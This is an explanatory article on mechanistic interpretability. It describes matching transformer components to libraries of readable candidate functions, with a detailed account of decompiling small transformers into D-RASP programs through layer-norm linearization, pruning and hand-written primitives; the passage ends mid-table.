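# Explaining neural network components by matching them to libraries of candidate functions

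## What it means to match a component to a candidate function

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets the network's weights, which may number in the billions, without revealing what they do. One way to find out is to take a single part of the network, called the component, and search a library of simple, readable functions, called candidate functions, for one that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. The component can be an attention head, an MLP, a weight matrix or a neuron (terms explained below). A candidate that reproduces the component well enough, by a stated measure, is a match.

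*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, splits reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Matching is a way of doing the second step, so it is affected by any mistakes in the first. The survey calls it naive to treat a network's architectural units as the parts, because individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. A component that does two unrelated things may not resemble any simple function, even if the library is good.

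### The parts of a transformer

Most of these components are parts of transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. It looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. Models built like GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, add a second vector that encodes the token's position.

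From then on the model keeps one running vector per position. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer's results pass through it. The vectors have hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

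An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score for that pair. A softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, converts the scores for each query into a row of weights, and the rows together form the attention matrix:

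A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q and K hold all the queries and keys, and d is the length of a key. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the stream. In models that produce text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head attends to is separable from what it copies from them, so a method can try to explain the attention matrix alone.

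An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for a single entry just after the nonlinear function.

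Modern models also apply layer normalization before each attention block and each MLP. This operation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this stage as p = softmax(W_U LN(h_L)), where h_L is the residual stream after the final layer L, LN is layer normalization and W_U is the unembedding matrix.

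### The four steps

Matching methods differ a good deal in detail but share a common scheme:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record what enters the component and what leaves it.
2. Apply each candidate function to the recorded inputs.
3. Score how well the candidate's outputs agree with the component's.
4. Accept the best candidate if its score clears a threshold. Otherwise report that nothing in the library fits.

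*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) follows this procedure almost exactly for the MLPs of small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting and copying.

A candidate function is readable only if its inputs are. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The largest entry of a raw residual stream vector therefore has no particular meaning, and a function that picks it out explains nothing. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by first rewriting the whole transformer as a program in a language called D-RASP, where an MLP's input may be as simple as the relative frequencies of the tokens so far. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) use candidates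 that take the text of a sentence, rather than the residual stream, and return a whole attention matrix. Neurons are an easier case because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so a rotation would change the result. Ferrando and colleagues note that this makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own.

Agreement in the third step can be local or global. A local score compares the candidate's output directly with the component's. Hayes and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU), which compares two attention matrices cell by cell and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Identical patterns score 1, and patterns with no overlap score 0. A global score requires substitution, which means running the network with the candidate in the component's place. Huang and colleagues compute match accuracy, the share of inputs on which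 the modified model makes the same predictions as the original at every scored position, and require at least 90 percent. IoU can be high despite a small difference that later layers depend on, and a component that hardly affects the output will pass a substitution test with almost any candidate in its place.

### A small example

Suppose a component receives the relative frequencies of three tokens, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and returns (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The library holds three candidates, all from the list that Huang and colleagues search. "Copy" returns the input unchanged. "Square and renormalize" squares the entries to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divides each by their sum, 0.38, which gives (0.66, 0.24, 0.11) after rounding. "Keep only the largest" returns (1, 0, 0). The candidates' IoU scores against the component's output are 0.35, 0.51 and 0.96, respectively, so "keep only the largest"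 is by far the best match.

It has won on one input, though, and other functions would have done equally well there. A function that ignores its input and always returns (1, 0, 0) gets exactly the same score. So, to two decimals, does a function that raises each entry to the twentieth power and renormalizes. Two more inputs separate them:

| Candidate | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) |
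|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) |
| Square and renormalize | (0.66, 0.24, 0.11) | (0.11, 0.24, 0.66) | (0.39, 0.34, 0.27) |
| Keep only the largest | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Always (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Twentieth power and renormalize | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00) | (0.74, 0.24, 0.02) |

The second input rules out the constant function, and only the near-tie in the last column distinguishes the twentieth power from a true maximum. Even ten thousand recorded inputs would not rule out any of the three functions if the first token had a clear lead in every input.

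A real MLP's output is in the coordinates of the residual stream, so Huang and colleagues fit a matrix that translates each candidate's output into those coordinates before they score it. With only one recorded input, some matrix would map any nonzero output exactly onto the MLP's output, so every candidate in the table would fit perfectly. They collect 20,000 input-output pairs for each MLP.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of inputs. "Copy", "square and renormalize" and "keep only the largest" always agree on which entry is biggest. If the component's output went straight to the prediction, and only the top-ranked token counted, match accuracy would be the same for all three. "Copy" would then be the sensible choice because it is the simplest, and choosing it would imply that the component does nothing that matters for the task. Something similar happens in the models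 that Huang and colleagues trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The extracted program computes the token frequencies and passes them directly to the logits, with no MLP operation in between.

No function in the library matched one of the MLPs in their sorting model, and the researchers inferred its rule from a set of sample inputs. The MLP receives a mixture of the numbers larger than the current one, weighted toward the smallest of them. It usually picks out the largest entry in the mixture, which is the next number in order. When no larger number remains, the mixture is spread thinly over many tokens, and the MLP promotes the end-of-sequence token instead. Someone who looked only at inputs with one clearly largest entry would conclude that the MLP keeps only the largest and miss how the model ends the sequence. None of the five functions in the table comes close to describing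 an MLP in another of their models, which recognizes brackets nested up to four deep. That MLP receives the frequencies of opening and closing brackets and allows the string to end only when the two are equal.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest library is a fixed list written by hand. Its entries are called primitives. For MLPs with a single input, Huang and colleagues use a list with five kinds of primitives, including the three candidates in the example. A short list is quick to search, and a reader understands every possible answer in advance. But the search can only find functions that somebody thought to include. If a researcher works out an unmatched component by hand, they can add the new function to the list.

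Hayes and colleagues have a language model write the candidates. Given a summary of one head's attention patterns on sample sentences, the model produces Python functions meant to reproduce them. These functions can use standard grammatical analysis software, so a candidate may refer to a verb or to the grammatical head of a phrase, which would be awkward to express in a list of vector operations. The library is no longer limited to functions that one research team thought of in advance, but it does depend on the patterns the language model identifies in the summary. A long program is also harder to understand than "copy".

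A library can also consist of formulas that a search procedure assembles from smaller pieces. The researcher then chooses only the pieces and the rules for combining them. For neurons, the pieces may be human concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". In symbolic regression, they are operators such as addition and multiplication, and the goal is to find a short formula that fits the data. Hayes and colleagues name both approaches among the forerunners of their method. The number of possible formulas rises steeply with their length, so the search has to stop at fairly short ones or explore only a fraction of the longer ones.

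### Text descriptions and circuits

A more familiar kind of explanation is a sentence in plain language, such as "this neuron responds to dates". Researchers often write it, or have a language model write it, based on the inputs that activate the neuron most. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives reasons to be cautious about this method. In one experiment on the language model BERT, annotators gave the same direction in the model's activations very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Arbitrarily chosen directions also tend to yield plausible explanations.

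A sentence can still be tested by having a person or a language model use it to predict how active the neuron will be on new text, then comparing the predictions with the neuron's actual activity. But the result depends on the reader as well as the sentence, since one reader will count "next Tuesday" as a date and another will not. A function returns a definite output for every input it accepts, so everyone who runs it on the same texts gets the same score. It can also replace the component in the network, which a sentence cannot do, and Hayes and colleagues give this as a main reason for preferring programs. The score still depends on the dataset, and a candidate that scores well on one collection of texts may fail on another. Running the candidate makes such a failure easy to detect but does not prevent it.

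A circuit, by contrast, is a subset of the network's components and connections that suffices for some behavior. Researchers usually find one by intervening on the network. They might run a model on "the capital of France is", insert one component's activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer shifts from Paris toward Rome. If it does, that component carries information about the country. Researchers then need other methods to work out how the component computes its output.

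Huang and colleagues draw a similar contrast and add that automatically discovered circuits usually apply only to one input length and one sentence template. In a model that copies a string with no repeated tokens, for example, the token to copy next might be anywhere in the string, so a circuit would link the prediction to every position. The program they extracted needs only one rule, which is to find the position whose preceding token equals the current token and copy the token at that position. The two approaches can also be combined. Before matching any component, Huang and colleagues use a circuit-discovery technique to remove the connections that do not affect the model's predictions, which leaves far fewer components to explain.

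## Rewriting a transformer so that each component has readable inputs

The coordinates of the residual stream usually have no individual meaning, so a candidate function that takes them as inputs doesn't explain what a component does. Huang and colleagues point out that most theoretical translations of transformers into logic still produce one formula per coordinate. These translations grow with the width of the model, and no one can interpret the individual formulas.

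Huang and colleagues rewrite the model in terms of vectors that have one entry per token or one entry per position. They first translate the whole transformer into a program that computes the same function, which requires an assumption about layer normalization. Then they delete as much of the program as they can before matching any of its components to candidate functions.

### RASP and D-RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. An attention head corresponds to a pair of operations. "Select" marks every pair of positions that satisfies a condition, and "aggregate"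 then averages, for each position, the values at the positions paired with it. To reverse "hey", a program uses select to pair each position with the one equally far from the other end, then uses aggregate to retrieve the token there. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

People write RASP programs by hand, and *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns them into transformer weights. Huang and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from ordinarily trained transformers to programs. A trained head gives positions graded weights rather than a yes or a no, so their dialect, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), keeps the softmax.

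Every D-RASP program begins with two activation variables. The vector token(i) has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the token at position i and 0 everywhere else. The vector pos(i) has one entry per possible position, with a 1 in entry i. Four operations build everything else:

| Operation | What it computes | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select(q=u, k=v, op=A) | α(i, s) = u(i)ᵀ A v(s) | one term of a head's attention scores |
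| aggregate(s=α₁+…+αₚ, v=w) | Σ a(i, s) w(s) over s ≤ i, where a(i, ·) is the softmax of the summed scores | a head's weighted average |
| element_wise_op(v₁, …, vₘ, func=f) | f(v₁(i), …, vₘ(i)) | an MLP |
| project(inp=v, op=A) | A v(i) | one contribution to the logits |

Here i is the attending position and s is the position it attends to. A second form of select, α(i, s) = b v(s), favors some keys regardless of the query. The last line of a program adds up the projections and applies a softmax, or a separate sigmoid for each token in tasks where several next tokens may be valid.

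The program for finding the most frequent character in a string has three lines:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Line 1 has no selectors, so every position gets equal weight and a1 holds the relative frequencies of the tokens so far. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the string "obro" between a start marker and a separator. At the separator, a1 has 2/6 in the entry for "o" and 1/6 in each of the entries for "b", "r" and the two markers. Line 2 passes only the entries for ordinary characters to the logits, which makes "o" the prediction.

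### Splitting an attention score into four terms

Before the first layer, the residual stream at position i is E token(i) + P pos(i). The matrix E holds one column per token and P one column per position, and each column has as many numbers as the residual stream is wide. Let Q and K now stand for the learned matrices that produce a head's queries and keys, with the constant factor 1/√d absorbed into Q. The head's score for position i attending to position s is then

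(E token(i) + P pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E token(s) + P pos(s))

and multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

- token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token(s)
- token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKP) pos(s)
- pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKE) token(s)
- pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKP) pos(s)

Each term is a select operation, with the matrix in brackets as its op. The matrix EᵀQᵀKP has a row for every token and a column for every position, so its size doesn't depend on the width of the residual stream. The entry in the row for "7" and the column for position 12 is the amount the head adds to the score when a "7" attends to position 12. Huang and colleagues obtained equivalent programs from a model of width 256 that finds the most frequent letter and a model of width 16 that finds the more common of two bits.

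These matrices are often readable at a glance. In the sorting model, the token-to-token matrix has its largest entries where the key is a slightly bigger number than the query. In the string-copying model, a position-to-position matrix has its large entries just beside the diagonal, so each position attends to the one before it.

The head's output splits in the same way. Averaging token and pos separately, with the same attention weights, gives two new activation variables, which hold weighted frequencies of tokens and of positions. Multiplying the first by VE and the second by VP, then summing the results, gives what the head adds to the residual stream. Here V combines the head's value and output matrices. The next layer can use any of the variables defined so far as query, key or value, so a new variable may hold, for example, token frequencies averaged by one head and then by another.

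Huang and colleagues prove that this translation is exact for any GPT-2-style transformer whose layer normalization is linear. The resulting D-RASP program has the same output as the model on every input the model accepts, and its matrices follow directly from the model's weights. The proof goes layer by layer. If the residual stream entering a layer is a sum of activation variables, each multiplied by a fixed matrix, then the attention scores multiply out as above. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the stream leaving the attention block is also a sum of this form.

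Because an MLP is nonlinear, the translation feeds all the variables into one element_wise_op, whose output stays in the raw coordinates of the residual stream. The first MLP has readable inputs, but a later one may receive unreadable output from an earlier MLP that hasn't been matched to a primitive. Huang and colleagues concede that the variables aren't guaranteed to be readable, although all the variables in their final programs were.

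### Making layer normalization linear

The only nonlinear step in layer normalization is the division by the standard deviation. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, a component that makes the residual stream larger shrinks every other component's contribution. The scores therefore no longer separate into independent terms.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much the change in LayerNorm's divisor matters in GPT-2 Small. They removed each attention head's contribution to the final residual stream and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. Then they estimated the same change with the divisor held at its old value. The estimate was off by 49 percent of the average size of the effect.

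The linear layer-norm assumption of Huang and colleagues is that a constant can replace the divisor in every layer normalization with a negligible change in the model's outputs:

(x − x̄) / √(σ²(x) + ε) · γ + β  →  (x − x̄) γ′ + β

Here x̄ is the mean of the entries of x, σ²(x) is their variance, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. The right-hand side is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and the matrix can go into Q, K, V and the MLP weights. The researchers learn γ′ while pruning the program.

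Baroni and colleagues removed the division in layer normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. Removing it everywhere at once broke the models beyond repair, so they replaced one normalization at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large text dataset, the largest model ended with a loss of 2.399, against 2.374 for the original. Even after longer fine-tuning, the modified models had a higher loss than models that were fine-tuned the same way but kept their normalization. On the unfiltered Pile, a very small number of sequences raised the largest modified model's average loss to 130.

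This is good evidence that language models can learn to work without the division. It is much weaker evidence that the original models satisfy the assumption, because fine-tuning changed their weights. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals, since the internals are similar but not identical. Any program extracted from a new model would describe the fine-tuned version.

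Huang and colleagues do not fine-tune their small transformers, so they can test the assumption directly. They make every layer normalization linear and check whether match accuracy can still reach 90 percent. It often does not, and this is the main reason decompilation fails.

### How long the program gets

The exact translation has a select line for every pair of variables, so its length grows exponentially with depth. Suppose a layer with H heads starts with n variables. Each head needs n² select lines and n aggregate lines, so the heads add (n² + n)H lines and multiply n by 1 + H. If the MLP is split into separate MLPs with one input each, it adds one line per variable, including those the heads just added, which doubles n. After the last layer, n projections, a bias and the prediction add n + 2 lines.

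For models with four heads per layer, starting from the two variables token and pos, the numbers are:

| Layer | Lines for attention | Lines for MLPs | Running total | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 10 | 34 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,680 | 100 | 1,814 | 200 |
| 3 | 160,800 | 1,000 | 163,614 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 16,008,000 | 10,000 | 16,181,614 | 20,000 |

A one-layer model therefore needs 34 + 20 + 2 = 56 lines, and a four-layer model needs 16,181,614 + 20,000 + 2 = 16,201,616. A fifth layer would bring the total to about 1.6 billion. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the same recursion gives roughly 6 × 10³² lines.

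Huang and colleagues trained models of both sizes, 56 lines and 16 million lines, to find the most frequent character in a string. Pruning reduced both to the three-line program shown earlier.

### Pruning in three stages

Sixteen million lines are too many to write out and test one by one. The researchers therefore start with a coarse description of the model, in which one cut removes thousands of lines, and refine only the parts that remain after cutting.

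In the first stage, the model is a graph whose nodes are the token and position embeddings, the attention heads, the MLPs and the unembedding. An edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output through the residual stream. Each head has separate incoming edges for its queries, keys and values. Counted this way, the four-layer model with four heads per layer has only 532 edges.

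Each edge gets a gate, a learned number θ between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of keeping the edge. During training the researchers mix the sending component's real output with a constant vector. Sometimes they draw the proportions at random, and sometimes they use only the real output or only the constant. The effect of the proportions on the loss shows in which direction to move θ. Training minimizes

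KL(original ‖ pruned) + λ Σ θ

averaged over inputs. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities are from the original's and is zero when they are identical. The second is the expected number of remaining edges, and λ sets how heavily each edge counts. The constants that make layer normalization linear are learned at the same time.

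The gates and the constant vectors both come from Li and Janson (2024), *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Many earlier studies replaced a removed output with zeros or its average. Li and Janson argue that this deletes information about the current input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, but can also insert false information. It can make the input resemble a different one, or give later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training. They instead use the constant that harms the model's predictions least. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11 percent as much harm as zeros and 33 percent as much as the average.

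Learned constants let Huang and colleagues cut more edges, but a cut then shows only that the model can work without the part of a component's output that varies with the input. The component may still have supplied a fixed offset that the model needs, and this offset remains in the program as a bias.

The second stage breaks the surviving graph into paths. If a head receives its values from both the token embedding and an earlier head, its output becomes two terms, each with its own gate. This step requires layer normalization to be linear, because otherwise the terms would not add up to the head's output. The researchers also try to split the MLPs at this stage.

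**Query-key products.** The last stage multiplies out the attention scores of each surviving head, as in the four-term example, and puts a gate on each product. This stage needs no learned replacement. A constant key adds the same amount to every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax output. A constant query leaves a term that depends only on the key, which is why D-RASP has the second form of select.

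A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the model less closely. The researchers try many values and keep the shortest program that reaches 90 percent match accuracy. Among the models they could decompile, average match accuracy was 93 percent after the first stage and 95 percent after the third.

### Where decompilation succeeds

The choice of RASP as the target is based on a conjecture about length generalization from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), that transformers tend to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on when a short RASP program can solve the task. If they do so because they have learned to implement such a program, it should be possible to extract the program from the weights.

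Huang and colleagues tested this on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and binary addition, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. In the algorithmic tasks, the model must produce the answer, while in the formal languages it must identify every symbol that could legally come next at each position. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. Random offsets during training ensured that the models learned every position embedding. A successful decompilation required 90 percent match accuracy on inputs of up to 150 tokens, a threshold the researchers say they chose by common sense. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because a single differing prediction makes the whole string count as a mismatch.

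| | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, generalizes to longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, does not generalize | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, generalizes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, does not generalize | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which models failed to generalize were addition, parity (deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones) and copying strings with repeated symbols. The results for each task come from the model that generalized best among those trained with up to 108 combinations of settings, so they do not show how often a typical training run succeeds. The researchers also kept some models that generalized worse and checkpoints from partway through training. Among the roughly 30 models and checkpoints for algorithmic tasks, the linear layer-norm assumption held for exactly those with at least 90 percent accuracy on the longest inputs. After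 1,400 steps, one model learning to copy strings without repeated symbols was 99.9 percent accurate at training lengths but only 81 percent accurate on the longest inputs, and its layer normalization could not yet be made linear. By the end of training, the model was accurate on the longest inputs too, and its layer normalization could be made linear.

The five failures among the generalizing formal languages fit the conjecture less well. All five models were perfectly accurate at every length tested, but they could not be decompiled because they depended on the nonlinear part of layer normalization. One of these failures was expected on theoretical grounds, since C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, cannot express that language. Another of the five models recognized brackets nested up to three deep, although the researchers decompiled models for depths of two, four and twelve. A short program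 for depth three must exist, because changing the threshold in the depth-four program produces one. Failure to decompile a model is therefore weak evidence that its task has no simple solution.

Part of the link to length generalization could also come from the test. A model that breaks down on long inputs gives erratic answers, which the program has to reproduce. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were nearly perfect at training lengths and poor beyond them, requiring a match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Three became decompilable. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once layer normalization was made linear, even on inputs that the original models handled almost perfectly. So the erratic answers explain some of the failures, and the rest reflect how the models compute.

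#### Different random seeds

For each of the eight generalizing algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten models that had the same architecture and settings and differed only in the random seed:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More common bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More common bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
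| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of tokens | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Here too, the models that generalized were mostly the ones that could be decompiled, but there were exceptions in both directions. Two of the ten models for the interleaved strings could be decompiled into programs, although none of the ten generalized. Three models that copied strings without repeated pairs generalized but could not be decompiled.

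When decompilation worked, different circuits often yielded the same program. After pruning, the ten models for the most-frequent-character task had seven distinct graphs but only one program, since a program does not record which head or layer performs each operation. The programs differed more on the harder copying tasks. Rerunning the pruning on a single model with different values of λ changed the results less. For 10 of 21 models, every run that passed the 90 percent bar gave the same program, and for 17, the graphs from the other runs were always subsets or supersets of the one the researchers chose.

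Further training can also change the program. At step 3,300, a model that copied strings without repeated pairs found the next token by adding two selectors, one for each token of the pair. By the end of training, it used an MLP to combine three neighboring tokens into a single variable and matched on that variable. Both versions were more than 99 percent accurate at every length tested, so the outputs alone would not have revealed the change.

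## Matching MLPs and weight matrices to a hand-written library

Pruning leaves a short program, but most of its operations are still arrays of learned numbers. Each `select` or `project` line has a matrix with a row and a column for every token or position, and each `element_wise_op` line has an MLP. Huang and colleagues try to replace all of these matrices and MLPs with entries from a hand-written library. They start with the MLPs because the columns of a matrix that reads an MLP's output can't be interpreted until that MLP has been matched.

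### Fitting and testing a candidate

Most MLPs left after pruning have a single input variable. (The few that need several inputs have their own list of primitives.) The researchers work upward from the first layer and follow the same steps for each MLP:

1. Collect 20,000 pairs of an input x(i) and the MLP's output v(i). The input is an activation variable, such as the token frequencies so far, and the output is a vector in the coordinates of the residual stream. Leave out pairs where the gradient for v(i) is zero, since small changes to the output have no effect there.
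2. Apply a primitive f to every input to get w(i) = f(x(i)).
3. Find the matrix C that minimizes ‖v − Cw‖², the sum of the squared differences between the MLP's outputs and the translated outputs of the primitive.
4. Run the model with C f(x) in the MLP's place and measure match accuracy.

The third step needs no training. If v and w are matrices with one column per pair, the least-squares solution is C = v w⁺, where w⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of w, a generalization of the matrix inverse. C has one row for each coordinate of the residual stream and one column for each row of w.

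Suppose an MLP reads the frequencies of two tokens and writes to a residual stream with two coordinates. It returns (2, 0) for the inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), and (0, 3) for the input (0.2, 0.8). The candidate function "keep only the largest" turns the three inputs into (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a matrix with columns (2, 0) and (0, 3) maps these to the MLP's outputs exactly. The candidate "copy" leaves the inputs unchanged, and no matrix maps all three to the right outputs. The best-fitting matrix gives 2.32, 1.43 and 0.24 for the first coordinate instead of 2, 2 and 0.

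Copy would still have a match accuracy of 100 percent if the model predicted the token with the larger coordinate. The researchers use squared error to determine C, but match accuracy to decide which primitive to accept.

They test the copy primitive first and accept it if its match accuracy is above 92 percent. Otherwise they test the whole list and take the primitive with the highest match accuracy, after adding one percentage point to copy's score. If every primitive is below 90 percent, the MLP has no match.

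Huang and colleagues favor copy because it makes the program simpler. If w is the same as x, the MLP acts on its input as a matrix, which can be multiplied into the next one. A line such as project(v, A) becomes project(x, AC), and the MLP disappears from the program. The same substitution works for any other primitive, but that primitive's line stays. The drawback of the rule is that it selects copy at 93 percent even if another primitive would have reached 99. So an MLP that is missing from the program may still have been nonlinear, but its nonlinearity rarely changed a prediction.

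Errors from pruning also count against the 90 percent floor. One counting program was already at 90 percent before any replacement, so even a slightly inaccurate primitive would have failed, whereas a program at 100 percent can lose a tenth of its matches and still pass.

### The one-input primitives

The list has five kinds of primitives. Some have a setting, and each value of the setting counts as a separate candidate, which makes 14 in all:

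| Primitive | Output for input x | Settings | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | x | none | 1 |
| Sharpen | xᵢⁿ / Σⱼ xⱼⁿ in entry i | n = 2, 3, 5 | 3 |
| Harden | 1 at the largest entry, 0 elsewhere | none | 1 |
| 0/1-balanced | max(x₁ − x₀, 0)ⁿ, then max(x₀ − x₁, 0)ⁿ, then 1 minus both | n = 0.5, 0.05, 0.01 | 3 |
| Is-pure | 1 for each entry above τ and 0 for the rest, then 1 minus their sum | τ = 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 | 6 |

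Sharpen with n = 2 is the "square and renormalize" operation from the earlier example, and harden is "keep only the largest". As n grows, sharpen approaches harden.

The 0/1-balanced primitive computes whether ones or zeros are more frequent, using their frequencies x₁ and x₀. The small exponent n moves any positive difference closer to 1. If x₁ exceeds x₀ by 0.1, the first entry is 0.32 for n = 0.5, 0.89 for n = 0.05 and 0.98 for n = 0.01. When the frequencies are equal, the first two entries are 0 and the third is 1. The researchers try this primitive only on token variables in tasks whose alphabet is 0 and 1, apart from special markers.

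Is-pure checks whether a single token dominates the mixture, meaning that its frequency passes a threshold τ. Every threshold is above one half, so at most one frequency can pass. The output has an extra final entry that is 1 when no token dominates, which gives later operations a signal that harden does not provide. For the input (0.72, 0.18, 0.10), the output is (1, 0, 0, 0) with τ = 0.7 and (0, 0, 0, 1) with τ = 0.75.

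Copy can exactly reproduce any MLP that reads only the current token, because the input is then a vector with a single 1 and C can hold a separate output for every token. Even so, the program for finding the more common bit in three interleaved strings contains the line is_pure(token). Applied to a vector with a single 1, is-pure returns the same vector with a 0 added at the end, so copy could replace it here. That program had a match accuracy of only 92 percent after pruning, right at the threshold for accepting copy. Copy may have just missed the threshold, and random variation in the test inputs could then have put is-pure ahead. The name of a matched primitive can therefore suggest a computation that the MLP doesn't perform, such as a check for purity in this case.

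### Primitives for weight matrices

The matrices in select and project lines need no translation, because their rows and columns already stand for tokens, positions or other readable variables. Huang and colleagues substitute a matrix from the library directly and measure match accuracy. In a select line, rows stand for the attending position (the query) and columns for the position it attends to (the key):

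| Primitive | Entry in row i, column j | Effect in a select line |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 1 if i = j | Attend where the key equals the query |
| Shifted diagonal | 1 if i = j + c | Attend where the key is c less than the query |
| Every c-th | 1 if c divides both i and j | Link every c-th entry to every c-th entry |
| Special marker | 1 if column j is a given marker | Attend to that marker |
| Rising ramp | j/m, for m columns | Attend to the key with the highest number |
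| Falling ramp | (m − j + 1)/m | Attend to the key with the lowest number |
| Zeros | 0 | Attend to all keys equally |

The paper's table labels the rising ramp "decreasing" and the falling ramp "increasing". The special markers are the start of the sequence, the separator between question and answer, and the end of the sequence. Some lines have a vector instead of a matrix, either to favor certain keys regardless of the query or to add a fixed bias to the logits. For these lines, the library has vector versions of the ramps, markers and zeros.

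All the entries are multiplied by 10,000, so after the softmax nearly all the attention goes to the highest-scoring key or keys. With the diagonal primitive, a key that equals the query scores 10,000 and every other key scores 0. Even the ramps select a single key, because in a vocabulary of 154 tokens neighboring entries differ by about 65, which gives the second-best key a weight of about 10⁻²⁸.

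Huang and colleagues say they chose the large factor because the learned matrices often have large entries too, and because earlier theoretical work shows that transformers need large attention scores to produce discrete outputs. But this choice limits the library to heads that attend to every key equally or to the best key alone. It cannot represent a head that gives, for example, 60 percent of its weight to one key and 30 percent to another.

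Trained models often treat the separator differently from ordinary tokens because the first symbol of the answer needs its own rule. Each matrix can therefore have two primitives, one for ordinary tokens and one for special markers such as the separator. For an attention matrix, the search covers ten options for each primitive, or up to 100 combinations. For a project matrix, it covers only three options for each (zeros, the end marker and the diagonal), or nine combinations.

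The researchers replace the matrices one at a time, starting with the lowest layer, and try the combinations in a fixed order that begins with zeros. They stop at the first combination that keeps at least 95 percent of the pruned program's match accuracy. As with copy, they can therefore accept an early candidate even if a later one fits better.

If no combination passes, they simplify the learned matrix instead. They first train it with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which pushes unnecessary entries toward zero. Then they penalize the distance from each entry to the nearest whole number. Training runs for 2,000 steps but stops early if match accuracy falls below 91 percent of its value after pruning. If that happens, they return to the last version above that level. Finally, they round the entries if match accuracy stays high enough.

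Apart from the penalties, this training minimizes error on the original task, not the difference from the original model. In principle, it could make a matrix better at the task in ways the original model was not. The check on match accuracy limits this.

### Copying a string, line by line

The method works best on the model that copies a string with no repeated token. The extracted program has seven lines:

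| Line | Result | Operation | Reads | Matrix |
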